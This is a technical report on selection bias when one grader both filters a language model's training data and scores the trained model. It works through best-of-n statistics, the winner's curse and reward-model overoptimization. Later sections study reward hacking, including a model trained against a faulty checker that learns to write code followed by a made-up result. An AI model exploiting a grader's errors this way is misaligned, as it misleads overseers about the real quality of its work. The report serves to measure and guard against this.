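# Selection bias when the grader that filters training data also scores the trained model

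## How one grader comes to select the data and score the model

Developers can train a language model on text that a language model wrote. They have a model answer a large set of questions several times each, score the answers with an automatic grader, and train on those with high scores. The easiest way to check whether the model improved is to run the same grader on the trained model's answers and report the average score.

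But the grader sometimes accepts a wrong answer. That answer goes into the training data as an example to imitate, and if the trained model imitates it, the same grader will probably accept the imitation too. The reported score then rises partly because the answers improved and partly because the model learned errors that the grader accepts. This is a form of selection bias, because the same grading errors affect both the choice of training examples and the final score.

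A grader here is anything that scores or accepts an output, such as an answer key or a test suite that checks code. A reward model is a grader that developers train on preferences between pairs of answers, so that it can give any answer a numerical score. An LLM judge is a large language model that receives an answer along with instructions for marking it. All of these graders stand in for target quality, the quality people care about, such as correctness or usefulness. People can rarely measure target quality directly at scale, so anyone checking a grader needs a reference measure, which is the best available estimate of target quality, such as human ratings or a stronger judge's scores.

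### From prompts to a reported score

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on refining language models after their initial training, divides the procedure, usually called rejection sampling, into four steps. The developer chooses prompts (questions or instructions) and a reward model, samples several completions of each prompt from the current model, ranks the completions by reward, and fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) on the top ones.

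Keeping "the top ones" can mean keeping the best completion for each prompt or the best completions overall. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four completions each, the per-prompt rule keeps one completion for every prompt, including a mediocre one that scored 0.6. Keeping the best five overall gives two completions for the third prompt and none for the fifth. Under the overall rule, a grader that is lenient about one type of prompt also shifts the mix of prompts in the training data.

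Other pipelines use a threshold. In *FineInstructions* (2026), a small LLM judge scores a large set of synthetic question-and-answer pairs and removes those below 4 out of 5. In *Marathoner* (2026), the grader is a set of unit tests, small programs that check whether software behaves as it should. An AI agent attempted tens of thousands of computer tasks, and the developers trained a second, smaller model on the 40,820 runs whose results passed every test. The grader determines which examples a model is trained on even when a different model wrote them.

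In best-of-n, the developer samples n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Lambert notes that it can also be used to answer questions without any training, by giving the user the highest-scoring output. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that many papers write "rejection sampling" when they mean best-of-n, whereas the statistical method of that name accepts each sample at random, with a probability calculated so that the accepted samples follow a chosen distribution. In its looser sense, "rejection sampling" covers any procedure that samples outputs and keeps only those a grader accepts or ranks high enough.

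Developers can also repeat the whole cycle, with the newly trained model writing the next batch of answers, which is called expert iteration. More rounds, a larger n and a stricter threshold all raise the selection pressure, which is how strongly the procedure favors answers that the grader scores highly. A statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), warns that a larger n makes it easier to find outputs that exploit the reward model's errors.

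In the final step, evaluation, the trained model answers some questions and a grader scores the answers. The pipeline can therefore use a grader twice: the filtering grader decides which data the model trains on, and the evaluating grader supplies the score that people report. An evaluating grader counts as held out if it had no part in selecting data, in training, in tuning, or in choosing among checkpoints, the versions of a model saved at different points in its training. Developers don't have to use the same grader for both roles, but doing so is very convenient.

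### The double role in practice

Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a 111-billion-parameter model for business customers, is unusually explicit about using one grader for both purposes. Cohere trained one reward model "for use in online preference learning, evaluation, and data filtering".

In the last phase of training, Cohere sampled four completions per prompt, ranked them with the reward model and fine-tuned on the top-ranked ones. The next step trained on pairs of better and worse answers, using the completions the reward model scored highest and lowest. For mathematics and code, Cohere built the pairs using correct answers and passed unit tests, but then deleted any pair in which the reward model gave the answer labeled better a lower score. For instruction-following, Cohere also repeatedly generated completions with the latest checkpoints, scored them with the reward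 model and retrained. Some of the human preference data used to train Command A was also used to train the reward model.

Using the same grader to select data and score the model does not necessarily inflate Cohere's published comparisons. Those against rival models come from panels of LLM judges and from human annotators, about 65 of them for a typical comparison on 800 prompts. In the annotators' judgments, the last phase of training raised Command A's win rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o on general prompts from 43.2% to 50.4%. Human preferences had also shaped the reward model, so the annotators were not fully independent of it, but its errors did not carry over into their judgments.

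Other developers do use one grader for both the reward and the reported score. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained on rewards from GPT-4o, which graded answers using the template from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The same version of GPT-4o then scored the model on SimpleQA. According to the paper, a weaker grader may mark long, wrong answers as correct and so misdirect the training.

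Sometimes the same grader filters the training data and scores the model without anyone having chosen this. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API, a free Google tool that scores how toxic a text is. In 29 of them the tool filtered training text, and in 61 it helped to evaluate language models. One laboratory can clean a corpus with the tool, and another can publish a benchmark that relies on it. A model trained on that corpus and tested on that benchmark is then scored by the same grader that filtered its training data.

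### Score, quality and error

Write the grader's score for an answer as S = Q + E, where Q is target quality and E is whatever the grader gets wrong, in either direction. Average over a model's answers before and after training, and the gain in score splits the same way:

gain in S = gain in Q + change in E

The last term is the inflation, the part of a gain in score that is not matched by a gain in target quality. Inflation occurs only when the grader's average error grows from the old model to the new one, so a constant error causes none. If a grader gives every answer five points too many, both models get the extra five points and the difference between their scores is still correct.

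Selection alone is enough to widen the gap between the grader's score and the true accuracy. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and the grader accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones (its false-positive rate). It keeps 66 answers, 54 right and 12 wrong. Only 82% of the kept answers are right, but the grader counts all 66 as right.

| | Grader's score | Actually right | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
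| All 100 answers | 66% | 60% | 6 points |
| The 66 kept | 100% | 82% | 18 points |
| Gain | 34 points | 22 points | 12 points |

The kept answers are much better than the original hundred, and a developer would be right to train on them. But the grader's score overstates the improvement by 12 points. The grader's error rates are the same as before, but the set of answers has changed, because the filter removed all the wrong answers the grader could detect and kept the ones it could not.

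A grader good enough to choose the training data is not necessarily good enough to score the trained model. The error in its average score depends on the outputs it grades, and the pipeline is meant to change those outputs.

The model trained on the 66 kept answers will write new ones, and its score from the same grader won't be 100%. How much the grader still inflates that score depends on why it accepted the 12 wrong answers. If it accepted them because of unrelated mistakes, they have little in common for a model to learn. If it accepted them because each presented a false result in a neat derivation, the model can learn to write neat derivations of false results. A grading error that depends on a feature of the question or the answer, as in the second case, is a systematic error.

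### New prompts do not make a new grader

Developers know not to test a model on its training data, so they hold something out for testing. In this pipeline, they can hold out the prompts, the sampled outputs and the grader.

The evaluation needs at least new answers from the trained model, because grading the 66 kept answers again would give 100% by construction and wouldn't measure the model. New prompts also show whether the model learned anything beyond the training questions. But if the grader overrates neat derivations, it will still overrate them in new answers to new prompts.

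Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) show the difference in an experiment in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*. They generated questions from roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents, each with a source passage and a rubric of five to ten weighted criteria. The model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, saw only the questions and wrote 32 answers to each. An LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, scored each answer using the question, passage and rubric. Reinforcement learning then used the scores to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, rather than discarding the low-scoring ones.

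The team set aside 15% of the questions for testing. On those, the untrained model earned 26.1% of the available marks, a version trained on ordinary question-and-answer pairs earned 41.8%, and the reinforcement-learning version earned 71.7%. The prompts and outputs were new, but the same GPT-OSS-20B graded them. The team also used this judge a third way, to pick the reported checkpoint by held-out score.

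Bhattarai and colleagues correctly infer from the rise on unseen questions that the improvement was not confined to the training prompts. They also concede that the check cannot rule out reward hacking specific to this judge, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's errors instead of doing the task.

The other evidence comes from four benchmarks scored with answer keys instead of by the judge. Accuracy rose by 0.9 points on GSM8K (school mathematics), 2.8 on MATH (competition problems), and 8.7 and 8.1 on two versions of GPQA, a graduate-level science test. The gap between these gains and the 46-point rise in the judge's score does not measure inflation, because the benchmarks test other skills, and a real gain at explaining technical documents need not carry over to arithmetic. The gains suggest that the training taught the model something, but they come from a single run without error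 bars, and the untrained model's GPQA accuracy was close to that of random guessing among four options. It is unclear how much of the 46-point rise reflects better quality, because nobody scored the explanation task with a grader that had not also selected the training data.

Switching graders isolates the grader's effect only if everything else stays the same. *Autorubric* (2026) reports an experiment in which one Gemini model judged answers during both training and evaluation. On 81 validation prompts, the number of answers with a perfect score rose from 21 before training to 30 after. With GPT-5.4-mini as a second judge, it rose from 25 to 26. The first judge may have inflated the gain, but the second judge scored freshly sampled answers, so the paper acknowledges that the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the judge. With only 81 prompts, chance differences between the samples could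 account for much of the gap. The average scores don't settle the question either, because both judges gave the trained model 0.795 and differed only in that the second scored the untrained model higher.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) has the cleaner design. Every 20 training steps, the current model answers a set of prompts unlike those in training, and two judges score each response: the one that supplies the training reward and a stronger one from a different model family. Because both judges score the same responses, any divergence between their scores comes from the judges. The paper describes the stronger judge as a reference measure, not the truth, but a constant bias in either judge cannot produce a gap that widens during training.

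### Two problems that look similar

Training on test questions also inflates scores. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) gives the standard account of this contamination, in which public benchmarks may leak into a model's training data and raise its reported performance. This problem comes from the questions, so it can occur even when the grader is a flawless answer key, and new, unpublished questions solve it. New questions help much less when the grader also filtered the training data, as the Rubric-Grounded experiment shows.

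*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) defines evaluator self-bias as an LLM giving its own model's outputs higher scores than they warrant. This can happen without any filtering. A developer who filters with a leaky set of unit tests and then reports the pass rate on the same tests will also overstate the result, even though unit tests have no prose style to favour. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) distinguishes contamination from self-bias and also describes preference leakage, which is closer to selection bias. It occurs when the model that generated the training data is related to the judge that evaluates the result. The trained model then picks up the judge's preferences from the training examples, even without a filter. A single pipeline can have all of these problems at once, which is one reason why relatedness between models matters when choosing a second grader.

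### Double dipping

Statisticians knew of the underlying problem long before language models existed. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) call it "double dipping" to choose a question using some data and then answer it using the same data. They trace the worry to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who wrote in 1949 that researchers constantly take hints from their data about which hypotheses to test on those data. In 1992 Leo Breiman called the practice "a quiet scandal in the statistical community". Later authors documented it in neuroscience, genomics and ecology.

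The simplest case is the winner's curse. If someone measures several candidates with some noise and picks the one with the highest measurement, that measurement will on average be too high, because a lucky error helped the candidate win. In simulations by Neufeld and colleagues where the candidates did not really differ, a standard 90% confidence interval around the winner contained the true value less than 1% of the time. Where one candidate was clearly best, the interval contained the true value 89% of the time. Best-of-n is the same process, with sampled answers as the candidates and the grader's error as the noise.

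Repeating the exercise does not protect against selection bias. Biau (2026), in *The Random Analyst*, considers 2,981 unbiased estimates of a quantity whose true value is zero, each with a standard error of 0.1. The largest of them averages about 0.35. It also varies much less from one repetition to the next than any single estimate does, so independent studies that all report the largest will agree closely and all be wrong. Similarly, if someone reruns a training pipeline from scratch with the same grader and gets the same gain, the agreement does not show that the gain is real.

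The classical remedy is to select on one sample and evaluate on another, which works because the noise is specific to each sample. A grader's systematic errors, however, recur on every new set of prompts, so the equivalent of a fresh sample is a different grader with different errors. Biau warns that a holdout can lose its independence if analysts keep returning to it and use the results to choose their next analysis. Likewise, a developer who scores every run with a second grader and keeps the highest-scoring checkpoint has turned that grader into another filtering grader.

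## Calculating how far selection inflates the grader's scores

In the earlier pass/fail example, selection alone inflated scores by 12 points. Reward models and most LLM judges instead score answers on a scale, so the inflation depends on how much the answers differ in quality, how much the grader errs, and what fraction of answers the pipeline keeps. The calculations here cover only the selected answers, before a model trains on them and picks up some of the grader's errors.

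### Best of n with normal errors

Suppose a model answers one prompt many times. Each answer has a quality Q, and the grader scores it with an error E, each measured from its average. Assume that Q and E are independent and follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, with variances of 0.64 for Q and 0.36 for E. The score S = Q + E then has a variance of 1, and 64% of the variance in scores comes from differences in quality.

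If we sample 16 answers and keep the one with the highest score, that answer will score about 1.77 above average, which is the average maximum of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution. Because quality and error are normally distributed, each one's expected share of a high score equals its share of the variance. An answer that scores s above average therefore has an expected quality of 0.64s and an expected error of 0.36s. For the kept answer, the expected quality is 1.13 above average and the expected error, which is the inflation, is 0.64.

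| Selection | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 1.03 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Best of 16 | 1.77 | 1.13 | 0.64 |
| Best of 64 | 2.34 | 1.50 | 0.84 |
| Top 10% of a large pool | 1.75 | 1.12 | 0.63 |

The last row describes a filter that keeps a fixed fraction p of the answers. The average of the top fraction p of a standard normal distribution is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off, divided by p. For the top 10%, the cut-off is 1.28 and the height there is 0.1755, so the average is 1.755. Animal breeders call this average the selection intensity, and lecture notes on quantitative genetics from the University of Washington (2020) list it as 1.40 for the top 20% and 2.67 for the top 1%. Keeping the top 10% of a large pool is stricter than taking the best of each batch of ten, because best-of-ten keeps one answer even from a bad batch. The best of ten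 averages 1.54, according to a University of Washington table of normal order statistics.

In general:

gain in score = κ × σ_S

gain in quality = κ × σ_Q² / σ_S

inflation = κ × σ_E² / σ_S

Here κ is the strength of selection in standard deviations (1.77 for best-of-16, 1.755 for the top 10%), σ_Q² and σ_E² are the variances of quality and error, and σ_S = √(σ_Q² + σ_E²) is the standard deviation of the scores. Multiplying the table's values by σ_S converts them to a real scale. If a judge's scores for one prompt's answers have a standard deviation of 12 points out of 100, and 36% of their variance is error, best-of-16 inflates the score by about 7.6 points.

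Textbooks often replace κ with √(2 log n), which is accurate only for very large n. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) points out that the approximation gives 1.67 instead of 1.03 at n = 4.

In the table, taking more samples increases both true quality and inflation, and inflation is always 36% of the gain in score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) derives this split for reward models and calls the effect "regressional Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. If this effect were the only problem, true quality would keep rising with the score. So when quality falls while the score rises, either the errors are not of this simple kind or there is another failure.

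Hu and Tang checked the formula on real data. They had language models rewrite their own instructions, four rewrites at a time, and compared the rewrites on a small set of test items and on a larger held-out set. The error in their scores came from chance in a small test set instead of the grader misjudgments this report covers, but the algebra is the same. Across nine settings, the formula's estimate of the share of the winner's measured advantage that was real was off by an average of 0.064, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the formula's inputs came from the same runs, this is better evidence for the form of the equation than for its ability to predict new results. With only 16 test items, between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured advantage was real.

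Hu and Tang also show that an acceptance threshold can inflate a score even when there is only one candidate. If the candidate is worse than the current version by one standard deviation of the noise, its measured gain is still correct on average before the decision. But if it is accepted only when it looks better, the measured gain in the accepted cases is too high by about 1.53 standard deviations on average, because the candidate passes only when the noise raises its measured gain by more than one standard deviation.

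Decision analysts call the winner's curse the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) simulates a choice among three equally good options, and the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. The formula above gives the same number when quality doesn't vary and errors have a standard deviation of 1, because the highest of three standard normal draws averages 0.85.

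The disappointment shrinks slowly as the options move apart. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) reports that their first simulation understated it. With the true values one unit apart, the procedure picks the best option 73% of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.54, not the 0.22 printed in the original paper. A grader can therefore overrate its chosen answer considerably even when it usually chooses the right one.

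### What a second grader reports

Suppose a second grader scores the answers the first one selected. Its errors also have a variance of 0.36 and have a correlation of 0.5 with the first grader's errors. When a pipeline selects on the first grader's score S₁, the average of any other normally distributed quantity rises by κ times its covariance with S₁, divided by the standard deviation of S₁. The covariance between the two graders' scores is 0.64 from the quality they both measure, plus 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18 from shared error. With κ = 1.77, the second grader's average score rises by 0.82 × 1.77 = 1.45.

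The true gain is 1.13, so the second grader still overstates it by 0.32. In general:

inflation in the second grader's score = κ × ρ × σ₁ × σ₂ / σ_S

where ρ is the correlation between the two graders' errors, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of those errors, and σ_S is the standard deviation of the first grader's scores.

If ρ is zero, the second grader's score isn't inflated, however noisy that grader is, though a noisy grader may need many answers before its average is accurate. If ρ is above zero, larger errors increase the inflation. For example, a second grader with ρ = 0.5 and errors twice as large as the first grader's would overstate the gain by 0.64, as much as the grader that did the selecting.

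The formula also shows why the difference between two graders' reported gains measures only part of the inflation. In the example, that difference is 0.32, which is half the inflation. A developer who trusted the second grader would mistake it for all of the inflation. The other half comes from errors the two graders share, so comparing their averages cannot reveal it.

Quality and error may also depend on each other, for instance if a grader overrates good answers. If their covariance is c, the gain in quality becomes κ(σ_Q² + c)/σ_S and the inflation becomes κ(σ_E² + c)/σ_S, where σ_S² now includes 2c. With c = 0.1 in the running example, the inflated share of the gain rises from 36% to 38%. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), which drops the assumption of independence, likewise finds that a positive covariance makes error a larger part of the score, but that raising the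 score still raises quality as long as quality varies more than error.

### Measuring selection pressure in nats

Best-of-16 and a top-10% filter have nearly the same effect on the score. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence puts selection rules like these on one scale. It is the average, over the selected outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more probable selection has made each output. It is zero if selection changes nothing, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A top-10% filter makes every surviving answer ten times as probable, so its KL divergence is log 10, or 2.30 nats.

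For best-of-n, give each answer a rank u, the share of the model's answers that score below it. A single random answer is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1. The best of n has a rank below u only if all n answers do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives a density of n uⁿ⁻¹, so selection makes an answer at rank u more probable by that factor. Averaging the logarithm over the winners gives:

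KL = ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ log(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n + (n − 1) ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ log u du

The remaining integral is the average of log u among the winners and equals −1/n. Hence:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. Best-of-16 raises the mean grader score slightly more than the top-10% filter does, while moving the distribution less.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that this formula is exact when scores vary continuously and no two outputs share a score. A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible outputs, so its scores cannot be continuous. The formula then gives an upper bound, though many papers use it as if it were always exact.

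The bound is further from the true divergence when outputs repeat more often. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. More sampling can at most make the better output certain, which doubles its probability, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the bound grows without limit. The paper also proves that the gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely output. The bound is therefore nearly exact for long answers, where δ is tiny, but can be far too high for one-word answers.

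Tied scores have a similar effect. The pass/fail grader that accepted 66 of 100 answers can move the distribution by at most log(1/0.66), or 0.42 nats, because once one answer has passed, further samples change nothing.

Beirami and colleagues also show that the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a best-of-n answer outscores a single ordinary one, is at most n/(n + 1), or 94% for n = 16. The win rate is inflated too, because it is based on scores from the same grader that selected the answer. In the normal example, the best-of-16 answer is truly better than an ordinary one only about 87% of the time.

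### The square-root bound

The normal model needs the variance of the grader's errors and a simple selection rule. Russo and Zou derived a limit on selection bias that covers almost any rule. In *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2016), they imagine an analyst who computes many estimates and reports one after looking at them all. The bias in the reported estimate obeys:

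bias ≤ σ × √(2I)

For a pipeline, the estimates are the grader's scores, and σ is the standard deviation of the grader's errors. The tails of the error distribution must be no heavier than a normal distribution's. I is the mutual information, in nats, between the errors and the choice of answer, which measures how much knowing the errors would help predict the choice.

The choice among n answers can carry at most log n nats of information. In the running example, with σ = 0.6 and n = 16, the bound is 0.6 × √(2 × 2.77) = 1.41. The actual inflation is 0.64, less than half the bound. Much of the gap comes from using log n for I, which assumes that the errors alone determined the choice, although quality determined much of it. For a filter that keeps the top 10%, Russo and Zou replace log n with log 10, which gives a bound of 1.29, compared with an actual inflation of 0.63.

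The bound is too loose to correct a reported score, but it shows that the bias is zero if the choice carries no information about the grader's errors, however strict the selection is. Russo and Zou give the example of a biologist who keeps the marker with the highest variance and then reports its mean. With normal data, the sample mean and sample variance are independent, so this filter adds no bias. Using a second grader with ρ = 0 also adds no bias.

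Mroueh bounds the rise in the average score in terms of KL divergence. Under the same condition on tails, selection or training can raise the average by at most σ_S × √(2 × KL). For best-of-16, the bound is 1.92 σ_S, close to the actual rise of 1.77 σ_S. Because it limits the total rise, it doesn't show how much comes from quality and how much from the grader's error.

### Why overall correlation misleads

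All of these formulas need variances among answers to the same prompt. Developers more often check a grader by computing one correlation between its scores and a reference measure over a whole dataset. Much of that correlation can come from differences in prompt difficulty. If the grader and the reference measure both give low scores to every answer on hard prompts and high scores on easy ones, they will correlate well even if the grader can't pick the best of four answers to the same prompt, which is the only kind of comparison best-of-n makes.

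According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the most that any selection rule can gain from n normally distributed answers is κ × σ_Q. In the normal model, an imperfect grader gains κ × σ_Q²/σ_S. The ratio of the second gain to the first is σ_Q/σ_S, which is also the correlation between score and quality among answers to one prompt, so a grader with a correlation of 0.8, as in the running example, achieves 80% of the possible improvement.

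Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Each prompt came with four serious answers from Llama models, three from the 70-billion-parameter version and one from the 405-billion version. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared the results with reference scores released with the data. The measure of success was recovery, which is the improvement over random choice from choosing by the judge's scores, as a percentage of the improvement from perfect choice.

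The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers and 0.27 within prompts. The judge found the best of four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random pick. The normal model predicts a recovery of 47% from the overall correlation and 27% from the within-prompt correlation. The second prediction is much closer to the observed recovery of 21.0%.

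Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Based on these figures, only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47 comes from differences between responses to the same prompt.

Landesberg's numbers also allow a rough estimate of inflation. Within a prompt, answers that differed by one point in reference score differed by an average of only 0.18 points in the judge's score. Combined with the correlation of 0.27, this implies that an answer one point higher on the judge's scale was on average about 0.4 points higher on the reference scale. If that relationship is linear, about 60% of the rise in the judge's score from selecting with this judge is inflation.

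Other judges followed the same pattern on a sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The normal model predicts that recovery will match the within-prompt correlation, and for every judge the two are within six percentage points of each other. That is surprisingly close, since the model assumes normally distributed scores and these judges use a bounded scale.

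Tied scores explain some of GPT-5's poor result in the main experiment. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores, and it gave two answers to the same prompt equal scores 66.5% of the time. When Landesberg showed it two answers side by side and asked which was better, recovery on those pairs rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The improvement did not carry over to a stricter best-of-4 test with a fixed budget, so pairwise judging isn't a reliable fix.

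The choice of test answers can also make a judge look better than it is. Each prompt in the dataset had a fifth, deliberately bad answer. Including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, though the judge was no better at separating the serious answers. When a pipeline samples one model several times, by contrast, the answers may be very alike. Landesberg tested this setup in a pilot, where the overall correlation was 0.70 but recovery was just 2.2%. The exact recovery figure means little because the pilot had only 24 prompts and used another model's scores as the reference, but this setup is the closest to rejection sampling.

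A filter that keeps the best answers across all prompts does use the differences between prompts, and it will raise the average score largely by keeping answers to easy ones. The kept answers are better, but the higher average is little evidence of whether the filter found the better answer to any given prompt.

### Where the normal model breaks

Bounded scores are the most common departure. A grader that marks out of 100 can't overrate a perfect answer or underrate a worthless one, so its errors can't be independent of quality. Gains also stop once the selected answers score at the top of the scale. If 60% of the answers to every prompt are right and the earlier pass/fail grader has the same error rates on each prompt, choosing at random among the answers that pass, or among all of them if none does, raises accuracy from 60% to 74% with two samples and 81% with four. With more samples, accuracy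 levels off just below 82%, the share of accepted answers that are right.

If a grader is never wrong by more than ε, selection inflates its scores by at most 2ε times the total variation distance, which is the largest change selection makes to the probability of any set of answers. Mroueh gives a formula for this distance, which is at most 0.78 for best-of-16. A grader that is never off by more than 5 points would therefore inflate the score by no more than 7.8 points.

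Errors are more dangerous when their distribution has heavy tails, meaning that very large errors, though rare, are much more common than a bell curve allows. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes best-of-n when quality has a ceiling and errors are independent of quality. With normal errors, a huge error is so improbable that an extreme score almost requires high quality as well, and the selected answers approach the best possible quality as n grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails are somewhat heavier, quality levels off below the maximum. With still heavier tails, such as those of Student's t distribution, an extreme score most likely comes from a very large error on an ordinary answer. Quality then rises at first but falls back to the average of a random answer while the score keeps climbing, so in the limit the whole gain in score is inflation.

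Errors can also get worse among the highest-scoring outputs because bad answers are harder to grade than good ones. Suppose the errors are normally distributed but have a larger variance when quality is low, as might happen if a grader scores confused answers much too high or much too low. The highest scores then go to bad answers with large positive errors, and Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n can do worse than choosing at random. In one of their simulations where selection eventually failed in this way, the grader's rank accuracy was still 0.83.

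An average over all answers can miss these failures because best-of-n selects mostly from the top of the score range. At n = 64, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. A fault confined to that 1% barely affects an overall correlation or best-of-4. For the same reason, a test with 32 answers per prompt can't show that selection is safe at n = 64.

Such failures seem to be uncommon in practice. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the answers with the top eighth of scores were at least as good as the average answer. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a set of short programming problems. With one of those reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 points lower by n = 32. With Starling-7B, selection lowered accuracy from the start, with a loss of 16.5 points. A plain measure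 of how well the reward model ranked answers was almost as good at predicting where limiting n would help as a statistic computed from the top scores alone. Developers can therefore catch many of these cases with an ordinary ranking test, provided they run it on the task and the model they intend to use.

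## Which of the grader's errors the trained model learns

In the best-of-16 example, the grader's scores overstate the quality of the kept answers by 0.64. But developers rarely report those scores. They train a model on the kept answers and report the grader's score for its outputs on new prompts. That score can be much less inflated, because the grader overrates a new output only if something in it triggers the same error again.

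If a grader overrates neat derivations, a model trained on the answers that grader accepts can learn to write them. The grader's unrelated mistakes about individual answers have no common pattern for the model to learn.

### Learnable error and single-answer error

The grader's error E is the sum of a systematic error L and an error U specific to a single answer. Suppose L accounts for 0.09 of the error variance of 0.36 and U for the other 0.27, and that both are independent of quality and of each other. Each part's expected share of a high score again equals its share of the score's variance. A best-of-16 answer scores 1.77 above average, of which, on average, 1.13 comes from quality, 0.16 from systematic error and 0.48 from single-answer error.

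We assume that a model trained on the kept answers fully reproduces their quality and the grader's systematic error, but none of the grader's single-answer error.

| | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Systematic error | Single-answer error | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept answers | 1.77 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Fresh outputs | 1.29 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |

The fresh outputs overstate the gain by only 0.16, a quarter of the inflation in the kept data. In general, with σ_L² for the variance of the systematic error:

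inflation in fresh outputs = κ × σ_L² / σ_S

The most doubtful assumption in this simple model is that quality carries over in full. Some answers are better for reasons specific to one question, such as a lucky guess at a date, and imitating them won't help with other questions. If only half of the quality gain carries over, the fresh outputs improve by 0.57 and their scores still overstate the gain by 0.16, so inflation makes up 22% of the rise in score instead of 12%. The model also assumes that new prompts resemble the old ones and that training copies a systematic error at its original strength, though training could weaken or exaggerate the error.

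An ordinary accuracy check can't show how much of a grader's error the trained model can learn. Two graders with the same error variance inflate the scores of the kept data equally, but the inflation in the trained model's fresh outputs could be anywhere from zero to the full 0.64.

### Repeating the cycle

Suppose the developer runs several rounds of filtering and training, and each new model's answers vary as much as the first model's did. Each round adds 1.13 to the quality of fresh outputs and 0.16 to the systematic error in their scores. Single-answer errors don't build up, because the grader makes new ones on each batch, and they average zero before filtering. They add 0.48 to the inflation in the kept data each round, but the trained model doesn't learn them.

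Quality can't rise forever, though. If all of the model's answers to a prompt are equally good after three rounds, the remaining variation in scores is all error, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Best-of-16 then selects only on error and adds 0.26 of systematic error per round instead of 0.16.

| Round | Quality of fresh outputs | Inflation in fresh outputs | Inflation in kept data |
|---|---|---|---|
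| 1 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 3.39 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 3.39 | 1.27 | 2.07 |

From the fourth round on, all of the rise in the score of fresh outputs is inflation. By the sixth round, systematic error also accounts for most of the inflation in the kept data.

The effect of a real systematic error eventually levels off. If the grader favors neat derivations, for example, a model that already writes one for every answer has nothing more to gain from neatness. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for linear regression in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. Their filter accepts a data point if it is close enough to the prediction from the filter's own estimate of the true parameters, which may be wrong. As the number of accepted points per round grows, sampling noise fades and the retrained model converges to the filter's estimate. A stricter filter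 speeds this up but doesn't change the end point. If the filter's bias is small, the early rounds bring the model closer to the truth, but later rounds can undo some of that gain.

### What makes an error learnable

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, define a grader's errors as random if the chance of error depends only on whether the answer is right. They trained models by reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems, using an otherwise perfect checker with a deliberate fault, such as accepting any answer that contained a certain word.

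The models picked up the whole style of answer that tended to contain the word triggering the checker's error. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and then mostly worked through the problem correctly. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, reports final accuracy of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% for the faultless checker.

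The damage depended on how often the untrained model already used the word, and on how much higher answers containing it scored than other answers to the same question. A fault that worked only half the time gave too small an advantage for the model to learn it. Filtering has a similar requirement, because a filter can keep only what some model has already written.

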